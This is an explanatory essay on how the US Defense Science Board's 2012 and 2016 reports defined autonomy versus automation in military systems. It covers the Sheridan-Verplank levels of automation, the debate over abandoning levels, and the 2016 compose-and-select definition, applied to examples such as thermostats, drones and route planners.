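# How the Defense Science Board Defined Autonomy and Automation in Its 2012 and 2016 Reports

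## The Defense Science Board and the meaning of autonomy before 2012

The Defense Science Board (DSB) was a committee of outside experts that advised the US Secretary of Defense on science and technology. It published two reports that define autonomy in military systems differently. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD [Department of Defense] Systems* (2012) described autonomy as a capability that lets people and machines carry out a mission together, and did not formally distinguish it from automation. Four years later, the *Summer Study on Autonomy*, by another DSB group, made that distinction by defining a system as autonomous only if it can compose and choose its own courses of action. Engineers and military planners had already used the words "autonomy" and "automation" for decades, in several senses.

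### The board and its reports

The Pentagon set up the Defense Science Board in 1956, after the Hoover Commission, a panel on the organization of government, recommended a standing committee of scientists to watch for "radically new weapons systems" that new knowledge might make possible. According to the board's own history, by 2016 it had seats for forty-eight members, who served terms of one to four years, and for the chairs of seven other advisory committees.

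A study began when the department sent the board a formal request, known as terms of reference. The board formed a task force from its own members and other experts. The task force briefed officials on its results and wrote a report with findings, recommendations and a suggested implementation plan. The request for the 2012 report came from the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, the official in charge of buying the department's equipment, and the finished report went to the same office. Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and James Shields of the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory chaired the task force. Its members included professors, retired generals and admirals, and people from Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems.

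DSB reports do not bind the Pentagon. According to a notice at the front of the 2012 report, its conclusions do not necessarily represent the department's official position. A DSB definition is therefore advice about how to use a word, and the department's own directives can use it differently. The board no longer exists under its old name. In January 2026 the War Department (2026), as the Pentagon by then called itself, announced the board's merger with the Defense Innovation Board into a single new advisory body.

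### Automation, autonomy and the thermostat

In ordinary engineering use, automation means giving a task to a machine that performs it by fixed rules. For example, someone sets a household thermostat to 20 degrees. The thermostat then measures the air temperature and switches the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough, without anyone having to watch it.

It is harder to say whether the thermostat is also autonomous. "Autonomous" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law" and means self-governing, and in one sense the thermostat does govern itself. The 2012 task force noted that engineers first applied the term to the fly-ball controller of a steam engine. Two spinning weights swing outward as the engine speeds up, closing the steam valve a little, and drop back as it slows, opening the valve again. The controller regulates speed as a thermostat regulates temperature.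 If the older usage still held, the thermostat would be autonomous.

Later usage tends in the opposite direction, partly because "autonomy" has two everyday senses. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, called them self-sufficiency, the degree to which a thing works without outside help, and self-directedness, the degree to which it is free from outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that can clean a room unaided is self-sufficient. Their example for self-directedness was the Mars rover, which had little of it because NASA's engineers kept it under tight control. By this division, the thermostat is almost entirely self-sufficient but not self-directed at all, because the householder chooses the temperature and the thermostat cannot choose a different one.

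The answer also depends on how big a task one has in mind. Johnson and colleagues used the example of the driverless cars in the Urban Challenge, a race organized by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. A car that finished the course was fully autonomous for the race, but might still have been unable to go out for groceries. A car that could follow a road but not cope with traffic was semi-autonomous in the race, and would have been fully autonomous if the task had been to follow an empty road. They concluded that virtually any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. The thermostat does the whole task if the task is to hold 20 degrees, but only a small part if it is to keep a family comfortable through the winter at a reasonable cost, since a person still has to notice that the baby is ill or that the price of gas has doubled.

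Some newer thermostats are even harder to classify. They record when people are at home and set their own heating schedule, though by a procedure that their makers programmed. An engineer could reasonably call such a device either automated or autonomous.

### The Sheridan-Verplank scale

Machines can be ranked by their degree of autonomy rather than classed as autonomous or not. The best-known ranking came from research on underwater vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control a submersible's mechanical arms and sensors for jobs such as searching the seabed and recovering objects. They judged that nobody yet had, or knew how to build, a robot that could do everything by itself, though one would have been attractive. So they looked at ways to divide the work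 between a person and a computer. Under what they called supervisory control, the person would assign tasks to the computer and then monitor it, and the computer could take on a larger or smaller share of each decision.

They set out the possible shares as ten levels. Six of them, paraphrased from the condensed version that later writers usually reproduce, are these:

| Level | What the computer does | What is left for the person |
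|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | Every decision and every action |
| 4 | Suggests one course of action | Deciding whether to take it, and acting |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approving or refusing |
| 6 | Waits for a limited time, then acts | Vetoing the action before the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learning of it afterward |
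| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Nothing |

The scale ranks how a person and a computer share the steps of a decision: who lists the options, who selects one, who approves it, who starts the action, and whether anyone is told. It does not measure how capable the machine is. A thermostat is a very simple control device, but it is at level 10 for the one decision it makes because it switches the heating on without asking or telling anyone.

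Other people left out much of this when they copied the scale. According to Johnson and colleagues, the original table ran to three pages and set the person's functions beside the computer's, with arrows showing which depended on which. The condensed list describes only what the computer does. The original title also limited the table to "a single elemental decisive step", such as one choice within a longer job, but later researchers applied the levels to whole systems and teams. Sheridan later remarked that the published descriptions "have been taken more seriously than were expected."

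The numbering of the levels also varied, so two engineers could agree that a system was at level 8 and have quite different machines in mind. *Human Autonomy Integration*, a set of NASA workshop slides by Shively from 2015, credited Sheridan and Verplank with an eight-level scale on which a computer at level 8 "does everything autonomously". On the usual ten-level scale, a computer at level 8 tells the person what it did if asked.

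Sheridan and Verplank had written of levels of *automation*, but other engineers came to call the same list levels of *autonomy*. The word "autonomously" appears only at level 10 of the list's condensed form. On this reading, autonomy is the result of adding more automation, and no point on the scale marks where an automated system becomes autonomous.

### From a scale to definitions and roadmaps

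By the early 2000s, several parts of the US government had written schemes for classifying levels of autonomy, including the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Army Science Board and a Pentagon joint program office. In July 2003, specialists from federal agencies and their contractors met to bring these schemes together. Their group, the Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) working group, chose the Army's Future Combat Systems, a large modernization program, as its first client. At a second workshop that September, the group decided to settle the vocabulary first. This led to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publication *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2004).

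The group gave two definitions of autonomy. The first, from the dictionary, is the condition or quality of being self-governing. The second is an unmanned system's own ability to sense, perceive, analyze, communicate, plan, decide and act to reach goals assigned by its human operators. The definition of "autonomous" is looser. An unmanned system operates autonomously if it receives a mission from a person and accomplishes it "with or without further human-robot interaction". Taken literally, this excludes very little, since a vehicle whose operator intervenes every few minutes still qualifies. The level of autonomy was supposed to distinguish that vehicle from one that needs no help.

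The group proposed setting a level based on three factors: the complexity of the mission, the difficulty of the environment, and the amount of interaction with people. A detailed model would include many measurements of each factor, and a summary model would reduce them to one number on a scale from 0 or 1 to 10.

The ALFUS number rates what an unmanned system can do, whereas a level on Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale describes how a person and a computer share one decision. A thermostat is at the top of the 1978 scale for its single decision. It would presumably score near the bottom on the ALFUS factors because it has a trivial mission in an easy environment, even though it needs hardly any attention. The working group had good reason to add the mission and environment factors, since people buying combat vehicles don't want a scale that ranks simple devices like thermostats highest.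 But the change made it natural to treat a level as a property of the vehicle, and to plan for vehicles with higher levels.

According to the Defense Science Board's 2012 task force, the services did plan that way. Its members found that the services, and even groups within one service, were spending significant time and money on definitions of autonomy. They traced most of the resulting roadmaps to popularized versions of Sheridan's work. They said planners treated the levels as steps of increasing difficulty, assumed that a vehicle would stay at one level, and turned the computer functions needed for each level into milestones for developers. This is a critic's description, since the task force wanted the Pentagon to abandon levels, and the passage does not name the roadmaps. In *Anticipating the Onset of Autonomy*, a survey for the research organization MITRE, Grabowski and Rajkowski (2013)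 also found that working groups and steering committees had debated definitions and levels for several years, which offers some support for the task force's account.

Their survey covered more than 100 planning documents, only fourteen of which dealt with autonomy specifically. They concluded that before 2011 most planners used the word loosely, as a general label for more advanced unmanned vehicles. Planners were clearer about what they wanted from autonomy, which was in good part to save labor. A single Predator drone needed four operators. The Air Force's 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft described future swarms of "partially autonomous" aircraft monitored by one person. In 2010 the Air Force's *Technology Horizons* study called autonomy the "single greatest theme" for future capability. It did not define the word directly but listed attributes, such as complex decision making and the ability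 to adapt as the environment changes.

The Pentagon's 2011 roadmap for unmanned systems went further and separated automatic systems from autonomous ones. Automatic systems are "fully preprogrammed". They may regulate their own speed or steer along a set path, correcting errors as they go, but they cannot define the plan they follow. Autonomous systems are "self-directed toward a goal" and can work out which information matters to a decision. By these definitions the thermostat is automatic, as is the steam-engine controller that engineers once called autonomous. The learning thermostat is still a hard case, because the roadmap allowed that people might set an autonomous system's early behavior and that the system might later learn its own. The 2012 task force listed the roadmap in its bibliography, so its members had a recent Pentagon attempt at a formal line available when they declined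 to draw one.

### The 2010 terms of reference

The Under Secretary requested the task force before that roadmap came out, in a memorandum sent to the DSB's chairman on March 29, 2010. The Under Secretary began by writing that progress in the supporting technologies suggested the military could introduce "unprecedented, perhaps unimagined, degrees of autonomy" into its systems. The Under Secretary thought the effect might be comparable to that of "Net-Centricity", the linking of forces through shared networks, and worried that the department was holding back new unmanned systems by imposing the restraints of manned systems on them.

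The task force had nine tasks. It was to judge which technologies were ready for use, review the services' plans for missed opportunities, and look for more aggressive uses of autonomy. It was also to assess how autonomy would affect training and the size and shape of the force, how valuable it would be to adversaries, and what weaknesses heavy reliance on it might create. The remaining tasks concerned testing, the difficulties of introducing autonomous systems quickly, and the barriers to their use, which the Under Secretary said included "failures of imagination".

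None of the nine covers what autonomy is or how it differs from automation. The Under Secretary used the terms "degrees of autonomy" and "autonomous systems" without defining them, and asked the task force for a roadmap to realize the battlefield potential of such systems as quickly and efficiently as possible.

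## The 2012 report: autonomy as a capability of the human-machine system

The Defense Science Board's 2012 task force concluded that the military was making too little use of the autonomy it already had. It partly blamed the word "autonomy" itself, which made reporters and some military leaders imagine computers "making independent decisions and taking uncontrolled action". The task force therefore explained what it meant by the word, three times and in different terms. An ordinary autopilot that holds a course by fixed rules shows how the three explanations differ.

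| Where it appears | What autonomy is | Does the autopilot count? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive summary, page 1 | What makes an action of a system "automatic or, within programmed boundaries, 'self-governing'" | Yes, since being automatic is enough |
| Chapter 3, page 21 | A capability that "enables the larger human-machine system to accomplish a given mission" | Probably, if it helps the crew do the mission |
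| Chapter 3, page 21, a few lines later | "a capability that is delegated to the machine is considered autonomous" | Yes, once the crew hands over the steering |

The executive summary explicitly includes ordinary automation in autonomy by using the word "automatic". The delegation rule also includes it, because the rule does not depend on how the machine works. If the crew delegates steering, then steering is autonomous, whether the autopilot follows a simple formula or works out its own route.

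The mission definition is less helpful with borderline cases because, taken literally, it covers almost anything useful, including the engine and the radio. The task force meant it to shift attention from the vehicle to the people and machines working together, and contrasted it with the idea of autonomy as a "black box" that engineers can discuss separately from the vehicle and the mission.

The task force adopted the delegation rule "for the purposes of this report" after failing to find a better test. Its members listed things that computers can do autonomously, such as planning, allocating resources, analyzing images and learning. Neither good performance nor initiative separated autonomous software from software that was merely "smart". A route planner may do better than any person, but people don't see it as taking the initiative. A program that reroutes signals around a fault does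 take some initiative, though it may not choose the best route.

The 2012 report mostly keeps to its definition of autonomy. Its list of proven but underused autonomous capabilities includes automated takeoff and landing and an automatic return to base when communications fail. *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*, a notice the Federation of American Scientists published the week after the report's release, likewise explained that autonomy here meant automating a particular function within programmed limits.

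The Defense Science Board's task force did separate automation from autonomy in two places, though. On page 19, it called the move from "control with automatic response to autonomy" a major challenge for satellite operations. Under the delegation rule, a satellite that responds automatically would already be autonomous in those functions. On page 31, it contrasted two traditions in robotics. Factory engineers used control theory to make mechanical arms repeat precise movements in well-modeled surroundings, while the designers of planetary rovers used artificial intelligence. This contrast is close to the distinction the 2016 group later made, but the 2012 group treated it as a difference between two complementary styles of programming, like the parts of the brain that handle movement and thought. The 2012 group kept the older terms, which it admitted were confusing, to avoid adding more "ad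 hoc definitions".

### The governor, bounded rationality and supervision

To show that a machine can govern itself without thinking for itself, the task force cited the steam-engine governor, the first device that engineers called autonomous. The example shows that this broad use of "autonomous" is old, but not that it is still current. On the same page, the task force acknowledged that in artificial intelligence autonomy implies "bounded independent thought and action".

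The word "bounded" came from Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence research. The Defense Science Board's task force took his principle of bounded rationality to mean that a program or robot is limited by its information, the time it has to compute and its algorithms. A drone looking for a route through mountains, for example, can use only its map and sensors, the seconds it has before it must turn, and the search method its programmers gave it. The task force concluded that a vehicle's designers determine how independent it is.

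That conclusion is only partly reassuring. Designers can limit what a machine is able to do without knowing which of the permitted things it will do. A commander might know that a drone will never leave its assigned area and still be surprised by where it goes within that area. In discussing testing, the task force notes that autonomy software interacts with a changing environment in a non-deterministic way, so testers cannot list every condition and response in advance.

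The task force also stated that people supervise every system to some degree and that no system is fully autonomous, just as there are "no fully autonomous soldiers, sailors, airmen or Marines". Whether this is true depends on what counts as supervision. *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), from the office of the U.S. Air Force's chief scientist, Mica Endsley, gives a real F-16 system as an example of "full autonomy". The system detects an imminent crash into the ground, takes control from the pilot at the last instant, pulls the aircraft up and hands control back. The 2012 task force could have answered that people designed the system and set its limits. But if setting limits beforehand counts as supervision, the statement is true of every machine ever built and doesn't help a pilot judge whether anyone can step in. The task force also did not keep to the statement strictly, since its chapter on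 space systems describes degrees of autonomy "ranging from limited to full autonomy".

### The case against levels

The task force's best-known recommendation was that the Pentagon abandon levels of autonomy. It began by arguing that planners had misread Sheridan's scale, which was meant only to describe how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment in a mission. According to Canellas and Haga (2020), Sheridan made a similar point in 2018, explaining that the levels were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation".

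A mission consists of many functions, some in sequence and some at the same time, and people and computers can share each one differently. For example, a drone may fly between waypoints without help while one person points its camera and another decides whether to fire. The drone has no single level of autonomy, because the level is high for navigation and low for the camera and the weapon. The division of work may change again when the drone lands.

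The Defense Science Board's task force argued that planning by levels of autonomy leads to brittle systems, which work in expected conditions but fail when something unforeseen happens. A manager who aims for a level asks programmers for the computer functions that belong to it, instead of looking for the best combination of human and machine abilities. The military then has to add people to do whatever those functions leave out. Programmers also neglect the displays that let operators and commanders check that the machine is still pursuing the mission's priorities, and without those displays people don't trust it. The task force added that levels encourage an "us versus the computer" attitude among commanders.

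The point about simultaneous functions is the most convincing part of this case because anyone can check it against a real mission. It is a good reason not to assign one level to a whole vehicle, but it doesn't rule out assigning a level to each function at each moment, which is closer to what Sheridan and Verplank had proposed for a single decision. The task force itself described autonomy as a continuum, which is still an ordering, from complete human control to the delegation of many functions under high-level supervision. The claim about brittle designs is harder to assess because the task force made it without naming a vehicle that a levels-based roadmap had made brittle.

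The 2012 report also criticized the effort to define autonomy, calling it "counter-productive" and saying it had wasted time and money, even though the report had just given its own definition. These positions are compatible if the report objected only to a certain kind of definition. There is some support for this reading, since the report explained that existing definitions failed because they treated autonomy as "a widget or discrete component" and not as a capability of people and machines together. On that reading, its own definition was a correction. But the report also condemned the effort in general terms, and the delegation rule seems more like a way to end the argument than a contribution to it. The rule explains how to read the word in one report, but a program manager couldn't use it to decide whether a contractor who promised an autonomous vehicle and delivered an autopilot had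 kept the promise.

### The replacement framework and the Predator

In place of levels, the task force proposed a framework that does not score or rank systems, which its members called a candidate for the Pentagon to refine. In their briefing slides, *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, co-chairs Murphy and Shields (2012) stated the premise that people, computers or a mix of both perform each cognitive function, and that moving a function from a person to a computer affects performance, cost and staffing. Designers use the framework to examine these choices from three views.

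The *cognitive echelon* view covers who is using the system. A pilot and a sensor operator control one vehicle, a section leader plans missions and coordinates several vehicles, and a mission commander and staff direct the whole operation. Most existing autonomy was in the vehicle, where software turned waypoints into steering commands. At the higher levels, staff still matched dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand. Under the mission definition, a planning program at headquarters is as much a part of the system's autonomy as an autopilot is.

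The *mission timeline* view divides the work into a beginning, a middle and an end. Developers had concentrated on the middle, especially flying a planned route, and had given less attention to preparing the mission, changing the plan when something went wrong, landing, and sorting the data afterward. In *Transitioning to Autonomy*, slides for a NASA workshop, Murphy (2015) summed up the two views as a reminder to consider "not just the pilot" and "not just flight".

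Small drones launched by soldiers often took two people working full time, one flying the drone and the other watching raw video. The Defense Science Board's task force wrote that with existing technology, a soldier could instead ask the drone to find a class of objects in a given area. Software would choose the flight path and report likely finds, and one part-time operator could handle several drones. In later slides, Murphy warned about this kind of plan, citing research going back to the 1970s showing that people may not take over smoothly when automation fails. Air traffic controllers only advise pilots in a crisis and do not start flying the plane, yet people often assume that one person can watch several drones in the same way and take over any that gets into trouble.

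The third view, the *human-machine trade space*, covers the side effects of autonomy. The task force compared autonomy, which can expand what a system does, to a balloon that can burst if any of five trade-offs is neglected.

| Trade space | What designers have to balance | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | The best performance in expected conditions against resilience in unexpected ones | Brittleness |
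| Plans | Following a plan efficiently against checking that it still fits | Persisting with the wrong plan |
| Impact | Central against distributed control | High coordination costs |
| Perspectives | Local detail against the wider picture | Too much data and slow decisions |
| Responsibility | Short-term against long-term goals | Breakdowns in cooperation |

The report's example for fitness concerns unmanned aircraft in general. The military had expected to use them for reconnaissance, with 20 orbits, an orbit being the continuous coverage of an area by one aircraft after another. Demand rose to 85 orbits, day and night, which was more than the designers had planned for, and it became common for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol. The four operators of a Predator were a small part of the staff it required.

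The other two figures are about the Predator itself. Under perspectives, the task force reported that the extra data from the aircraft had raised the number of analysts needed to sort it by 30%, while only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. In a related passage that the Federation of American Scientists picked out, the task force wrote that each orbit needed nineteen analysts and that new wide-area sensors could raise the number to 2,000. Under responsibility, the task force wrote that "30% of the costs of operating the Predator could be reduced" by having the machine handle takeoff and landing. This could mean that operating costs would fall by 30%, or that 30% of them are of a kind that would fall by some amount.

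The task force cited no source for these numbers, and they don't all show the same thing. In the analysts' case, a machine made more work for people, but the cause was the quantity of data, which a camera with no autonomy could also have produced. The landing example is about delegating too little. None of the three shows that planning by levels caused the problem. They do support the decision to judge the whole human-machine system, because someone who looked only at the aircraft would have missed most of the people and much of the cost.

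### "The Seven Deadly Myths"

David Woods, an Ohio State University engineer and member of the task force, returned to these arguments in 2013 with Bradshaw, Hoffman and another colleague. Their paper, *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, quoted the 2012 report at length and commended it. Two of the four had also worked on the 2011 paper that distinguished self-sufficiency from self-directedness, and much of its argument builds on Woods's earlier research. The 2013 paper was written by allies of the task force and presents no new experiments, so its agreement with the report is not independent confirmation. It also reports that the task force's retired officers, technologists and academics unanimously found the definitions of levels irrelevant to the real problems.

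The task force had written of "self-governing" machines as if self-governance were a single quality. Bradshaw and colleagues' main addition was to plot a machine's self-sufficiency, or ability, against its self-directedness, or freedom, and to name two opposite mistakes. Over-trust means giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. Under-reliance means holding back a machine that could do the job, as NASA did with its early Mars rovers because a failure would have been so expensive. Even when freedom matches ability, the people working with a very capable machine may not understand what it is doing. Woods called such machines "strong silent automation".

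The distinction also strengthens the case against a single scale. A machine can be low in self-sufficiency but high in self-directedness, in which case nobody can say whether its overall autonomy is high or low. The distinction doesn't settle every case, however. Bradshaw and colleagues credited even a thermostat with a good deal of self-directedness within its limited task.

They also explained the comparison with soldiers, which the task force had not done. A Navy SEAL seems highly autonomous but depends on a team for things that no individual can do, and the team depends on other units and on the Navy's larger mission, so more independence does not remove the need for coordination. They criticized what they called the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over a person's task without changing anything else. Someone with a household robot no longer does the chore but has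 to set the robot's goals and monitor it, which takes different skills. They also cited Woods and Erik Hollnagel's "law of stretched systems", which states that whenever technology improves a system, people use the improvement to demand more and faster work. The growth from 20 orbits to 85 fits that description.

### The defense of levels

Other human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, thought the critics had gone too far. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) named both the 2012 report and the "Seven Deadly Myths" paper among the criticisms of levels, and judged that David Kaber and Mica Endsley had refuted them in 2018. It listed four of their arguments: levels give "semi-autonomous" a precise meaning by showing how a person and a machine can share control of a function; they let researchers study how automation affects people's workload, performance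 and awareness of the situation; they can change during a mission; and they concern decisions that a designer has to make anyway. Kaber and Endsley had published their own set of levels in 1999, so they too were defending earlier work.

Their point about change during a mission answers the complaint that levels tie a vehicle to one setting. Endsley had already applied it in the 2015 U.S. Air Force study, which gives each function its own level, from fully manual through decision aids to full autonomy, and lets that level shift as circumstances change. The task force's argument about simultaneous functions does not refute this scheme.

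There is experimental evidence on whether levels of automation predict anything useful. In a 2014 analysis of 18 studies, Onnasch, Wickens and others found that more automation improved performance and reduced workload while it worked, but made performance worse when it failed. They called this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. If this holds generally, the degree of automation is important information for a designer.

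In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that it does. Only four of the 18 studies had included anyone other than students. In those four, and in their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators, they found little sign of the predicted effects. They also cited a Federal Aviation Administration working group, which had found that several airlines trained pilots with rigidly defined levels at first but then dropped them, because pilots switch on the autopilot, autothrottle and other features in combinations that form no simple order. That finding independently supports the task force's argument about simultaneous functions.

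In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), where "DOA" means degree of automation, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied to a fuller account of the nuclear plant experiment. They objected that the experiment never tested what happens when automation fails, because a valve in the plant had failed and not the automated assistant. They added that it had no measure of routine performance and perhaps too few crews to detect a difference. They conceded that few studies had used real operators in realistic conditions, and that it was still an open question whether the lumberjack effect holds for complex systems at work.

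## The 2016 study: a line between automated and autonomous systems

In November 2014 the Under Secretary in charge of acquisition asked the board for another study of autonomy, to identify the scientific, engineering and policy problems that kept the military from using more of it. Ruth David, a consultant, and Paul Nielsen, a retired Air Force general at the Software Engineering Institute, led a group of more than fifty members from companies such as Amazon, Google and Boeing, as well as from universities and the armed forces. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), published that June, defines autonomy on page 4.

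Under the 2016 study's definition, autonomy results when someone delegates a decision to "an authorized entity" that may act within specific boundaries. Systems "governed by prescriptive rules that permit no deviations" are automated but not autonomous. To be autonomous, a system must be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action" in pursuit of its goals, using what it knows and understands about the world, itself and the situation.

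### What each part requires

The sentence about delegation is close to the 2012 task force's rule that any capability handed to a machine is autonomous, though it is a little narrower because it refers to delegating a decision. Someone who fits a governor to a steam engine has handed over a task, but whether opening a valve slightly counts as a decision is arguable.

The group expected designers to set the limits of a machine's behavior in advance, and wrote that only humans should be able to change the mission's parameters or the rules of engagement. In operation, a person could apply the designed limits strictly or loosely. An operator "in the loop" confirms each action and refuses any that falls outside the limits. An operator "on the loop" steps in only when necessary, and may allow an action outside the limits to take advantage of an opportunity.

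Prescriptive rules specify exactly what a machine does in given circumstances. Suppose programmers program a drone to climb to 300 meters and fly straight home if it loses radio contact for a minute. It will do this even if a thunderstorm is in the way. Under the 2016 definition, that drone is automated, at least in this respect.

The compose-and-select test requires two abilities. If the drone has three stored routes home and takes the shortest one that avoids the storm, it is selecting but not composing. If it works out new routes around the storm, compares them and takes the best, it is doing both. "Independently" presumably means that no person lists the options or picks one. It can't mean that the machine sets its own goals, because the group forecast that machines might be able to do that, but only in the long term. An autonomous system doesn't have to learn either, since the group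 discussed how to test "non-learning autonomous systems".

The last requirement, a system's knowledge of the world, itself and the situation, could be easy or very hard to meet. In its chapter on trust, the group wrote that self-awareness can be as simple as a machine's knowing its battery level, or can mean knowing when conditions have gone beyond what the designers assumed. Awareness of the environment likewise ranges from noticing ice on a wing to noticing that someone is faking the GPS signal. A toy drone meets the easy version, but the hard version would have excluded most machines of the time. The same chapter gives a lack of self-awareness or environmental awareness as one reason people might not trust autonomous systems. A machine with no such awareness wouldn't be autonomous by the definition on page 4, so the group must have meant that autonomous systems often have too little of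 it.

### Where the wording came from

A footnote to the compose-and-select sentence cites slides that Lawrence Shattuck, a specialist in fitting people and systems together, prepared for a NASA workshop in March 2015. In them, he credits the wording to the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), a research institute in Florida.

The slides are the source of only part of the distinction, though. They define automation by its efficiency and the structured environments it works in, not by fixed rules. A machine that followed rigid rules on a battlefield would fit the 2016 definition of automation but would be a poor fit for Shattuck's. The study group cited no separate source for its sentence about prescriptive rules, so it may have written that half of the contrast itself.

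Jeffrey Bradshaw of IHMC, lead author of the "Seven Deadly Myths" paper that had praised the 2012 report, was a member of the 2016 study. So were both co-chairs of the 2012 task force, Robin Murphy and James Shields. Murphy had spoken at the same NASA workshop as Shattuck, and had repeated the 2012 advice to abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy. The group did not say who proposed the IHMC wording, which could have reached the study through Bradshaw, Murphy, or anyone who had seen the slides.

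The Defense Science Board's 2016 group did not explain why the definition had changed, even though its membership overlapped heavily with that of the 2012 group. It wrote in its executive summary that autonomy "has many definitions and interpretations" and that the introduction therefore defines the term for the purposes of the study. This explains why the group included a definition, but not why it chose a different one. The group cited the 2012 report in its discussion of command and control, but only to note that the earlier study had found the subject to be an unsolved problem and had taken it no further.

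Perhaps the members did not see the new definition as a departure, since both reports describe delegation within limits. Or they may have wanted to draw attention to artificial intelligence, which they called the "primary intellectual foundation" of autonomy. They wrote that early robots were largely automated and that advances in AI were making more autonomy possible. This change would have been hard to describe if every autopilot had counted as autonomous, as it did in 2012. The reports still differ noticeably in attitude. The 2012 task force had complained that the word "autonomy" made people imagine computers making independent decisions, while the 2016 group put "independently" into the definition.

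### Autonomy at rest and in motion

The 2016 study divided autonomous systems by whether they act on the physical world. *Autonomy at rest* operates in software, and includes programs that plan operations or give expert advice. *Autonomy in motion* has a physical presence, as robots and self-driving vehicles do. Amazon's recommendation engine, which used customers' past behavior to suggest what they might buy, was autonomy at rest, and the line that packed its books for shipment was autonomy in motion.

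This division is separate from the line between automated and autonomous. A robot arm that repeats one weld is in motion but automated, while a program that composes and compares plans for an air campaign could be autonomous without moving anything. The terms do address a complaint from the 2012 task force, which had objected that people treated the autonomy of vehicles as fundamentally different from that of software for managing resources or analyzing data. The 2016 group made the software kind harder to overlook by naming it, and several of the projects the group recommended involved no vehicle.

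The group added the qualification that autonomy belongs to a whole system, not to its components. It also cited the "Seven Deadly Myths" paper for the qualification that "no machine—and no person—is truly autonomous in the strict sense", so it would sometimes write of autonomous *capabilities* instead of autonomous systems. It later made the same point in military terms, saying that anyone or anything that fights must follow policy, so in a sense no behavior is completely autonomous.

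This is consistent with the compose-and-select test. A sergeant ordered to take a bridge isn't free to attack a different one, but can still think of several ways to take it and choose among them. The test requires that limited freedom. But speaking of capabilities means applying the test to each capability separately. If a drone plans its own routes but lands by a fixed procedure, its navigation passes and its landing fails, so there is no single answer to whether the drone itself is autonomous. The 2012 task force had made much the same argument against giving a vehicle one level of autonomy.

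### How the group used its own words

Under the definition in the Defense Science Board's 2016 study, an autonomous system composes and selects courses of action. Many of the study's examples of autonomy do not do this, so the group must have been working with a different definition.

The problem is visible in the group's forecast of technology. It listed rule-based decisions for specific tasks as available at the time, and put "option generation, pruning" among the things likely to arrive in the near term. Generating options and pruning them is more or less what composing and selecting means. So a central ingredient of autonomy was still to come, and yet the co-chairs wrote in their cover letter that autonomous capabilities were "increasingly ubiquitous". In fairness, the forecast was about broad abilities, and it listed routing as already available, which suggests that machines could generate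 options for narrow problems. But much of what the group called autonomous did not need even that:

- Surveillance drones had delegated a few functions "to autonomy", such as station-keeping, which means holding a position.
- Some fast vehicles depend on "autonomous subsystems" to stay stable. These are components, which the group had said are not where autonomy is found.
- Commercial software had made order processing and the award of contracts "essentially autonomous" at the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and distributes military supplies.
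- Air and missile defense systems have an "automatic mode", in which the system finds and engages targets "autonomously" unless the operator calls off the engagement.

The group also proposed swarms of hundreds or thousands of cheap drones, each following a few simple rules and hardly communicating, much as fire ants link their bodies into a raft. One drone might fly at an enemy radio transmitter and blow itself up. If the transmitter went silent first, the drone would act as if another had destroyed it and go back to waiting. The group described these swarms as autonomous "by assumption". Each drone on its own looks automated, and although the swarm as a whole might adapt in ways that nobody had programmed, nothing in it would draw up alternatives and choose one.

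The opposite mismatch occurs in "Automated cyber-response", a project for which the group recommended spending $50 million a year for two or three years. Despite the name, it is one of the clearest examples of composing and selecting in the report. Sensors would feed information about a cyberattack to a program that develops options for stopping it. The program would have legal limits and rules of engagement built in, and would rank the options that stayed within them. If every option broke at least one rule, it would identify the rule, then look for a workaround or request a waiver. The system could carry out a lawful option against the attacker's weapon by itself.

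In one case the distinction seems specific enough for an engineer to implement and a buyer to test. The group proposed a competition to design an unmanned aircraft with an autopilot for level flight and for following waypoints, and with a software switch between "automatic and autonomous operating modes". It did not define the two modes, but soldiers were supposed to give this kind of aircraft an objective instead of a list of waypoints, so the switch presumably separated flying a given route from working out what to do.

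In the summary at the end of the report, on page 99, the group gave a different "working definition used during this study". It repeats the sentence about delegating a decision within boundaries almost word for word, but leaves out the exclusion of fixed rules and the compose-and-select test, and adds that the "entity" is a software algorithm. If the members did work with this definition, that would explain why so many of their examples fit the 2012 rule better than the definition on page 4. The group may have added the stricter sentences to page 4 late in the study.

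Outside readers took more notice of the stricter version. In August 2016, C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* quoted all three sentences from page 4. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Pentagon plans autonomous systems* quoted the compose-and-select test to explain what "autonomous" means.

### Four systems under both definitions

Four examples show what the new line changes. The first two, the steam governor and the drone that flies straight home when it loses contact, have already come up. The third is a route planner that takes a map of terrain and enemy radars, works out several ways home and chooses one. The fourth is an image classifier that has learned from thousands of labeled sonar pictures to tell sea mines from rocks.

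| System | 2012 delegation rule | 2016 definition, page 4 | What the 2016 group wrote about similar systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam governor | Autonomous | Automated | Called stability subsystems autonomous |
| Fixed return to base | Autonomous | Automated | Mentioned it as a fail-safe mode that an enemy might exploit |
| Route planner | Autonomous | Autonomous, on the most natural reading | Gave planning systems as an example of autonomy at rest |
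| Image classifier | Autonomous | Not clearly either | Wrote of "autonomous detection, classification" of mines |

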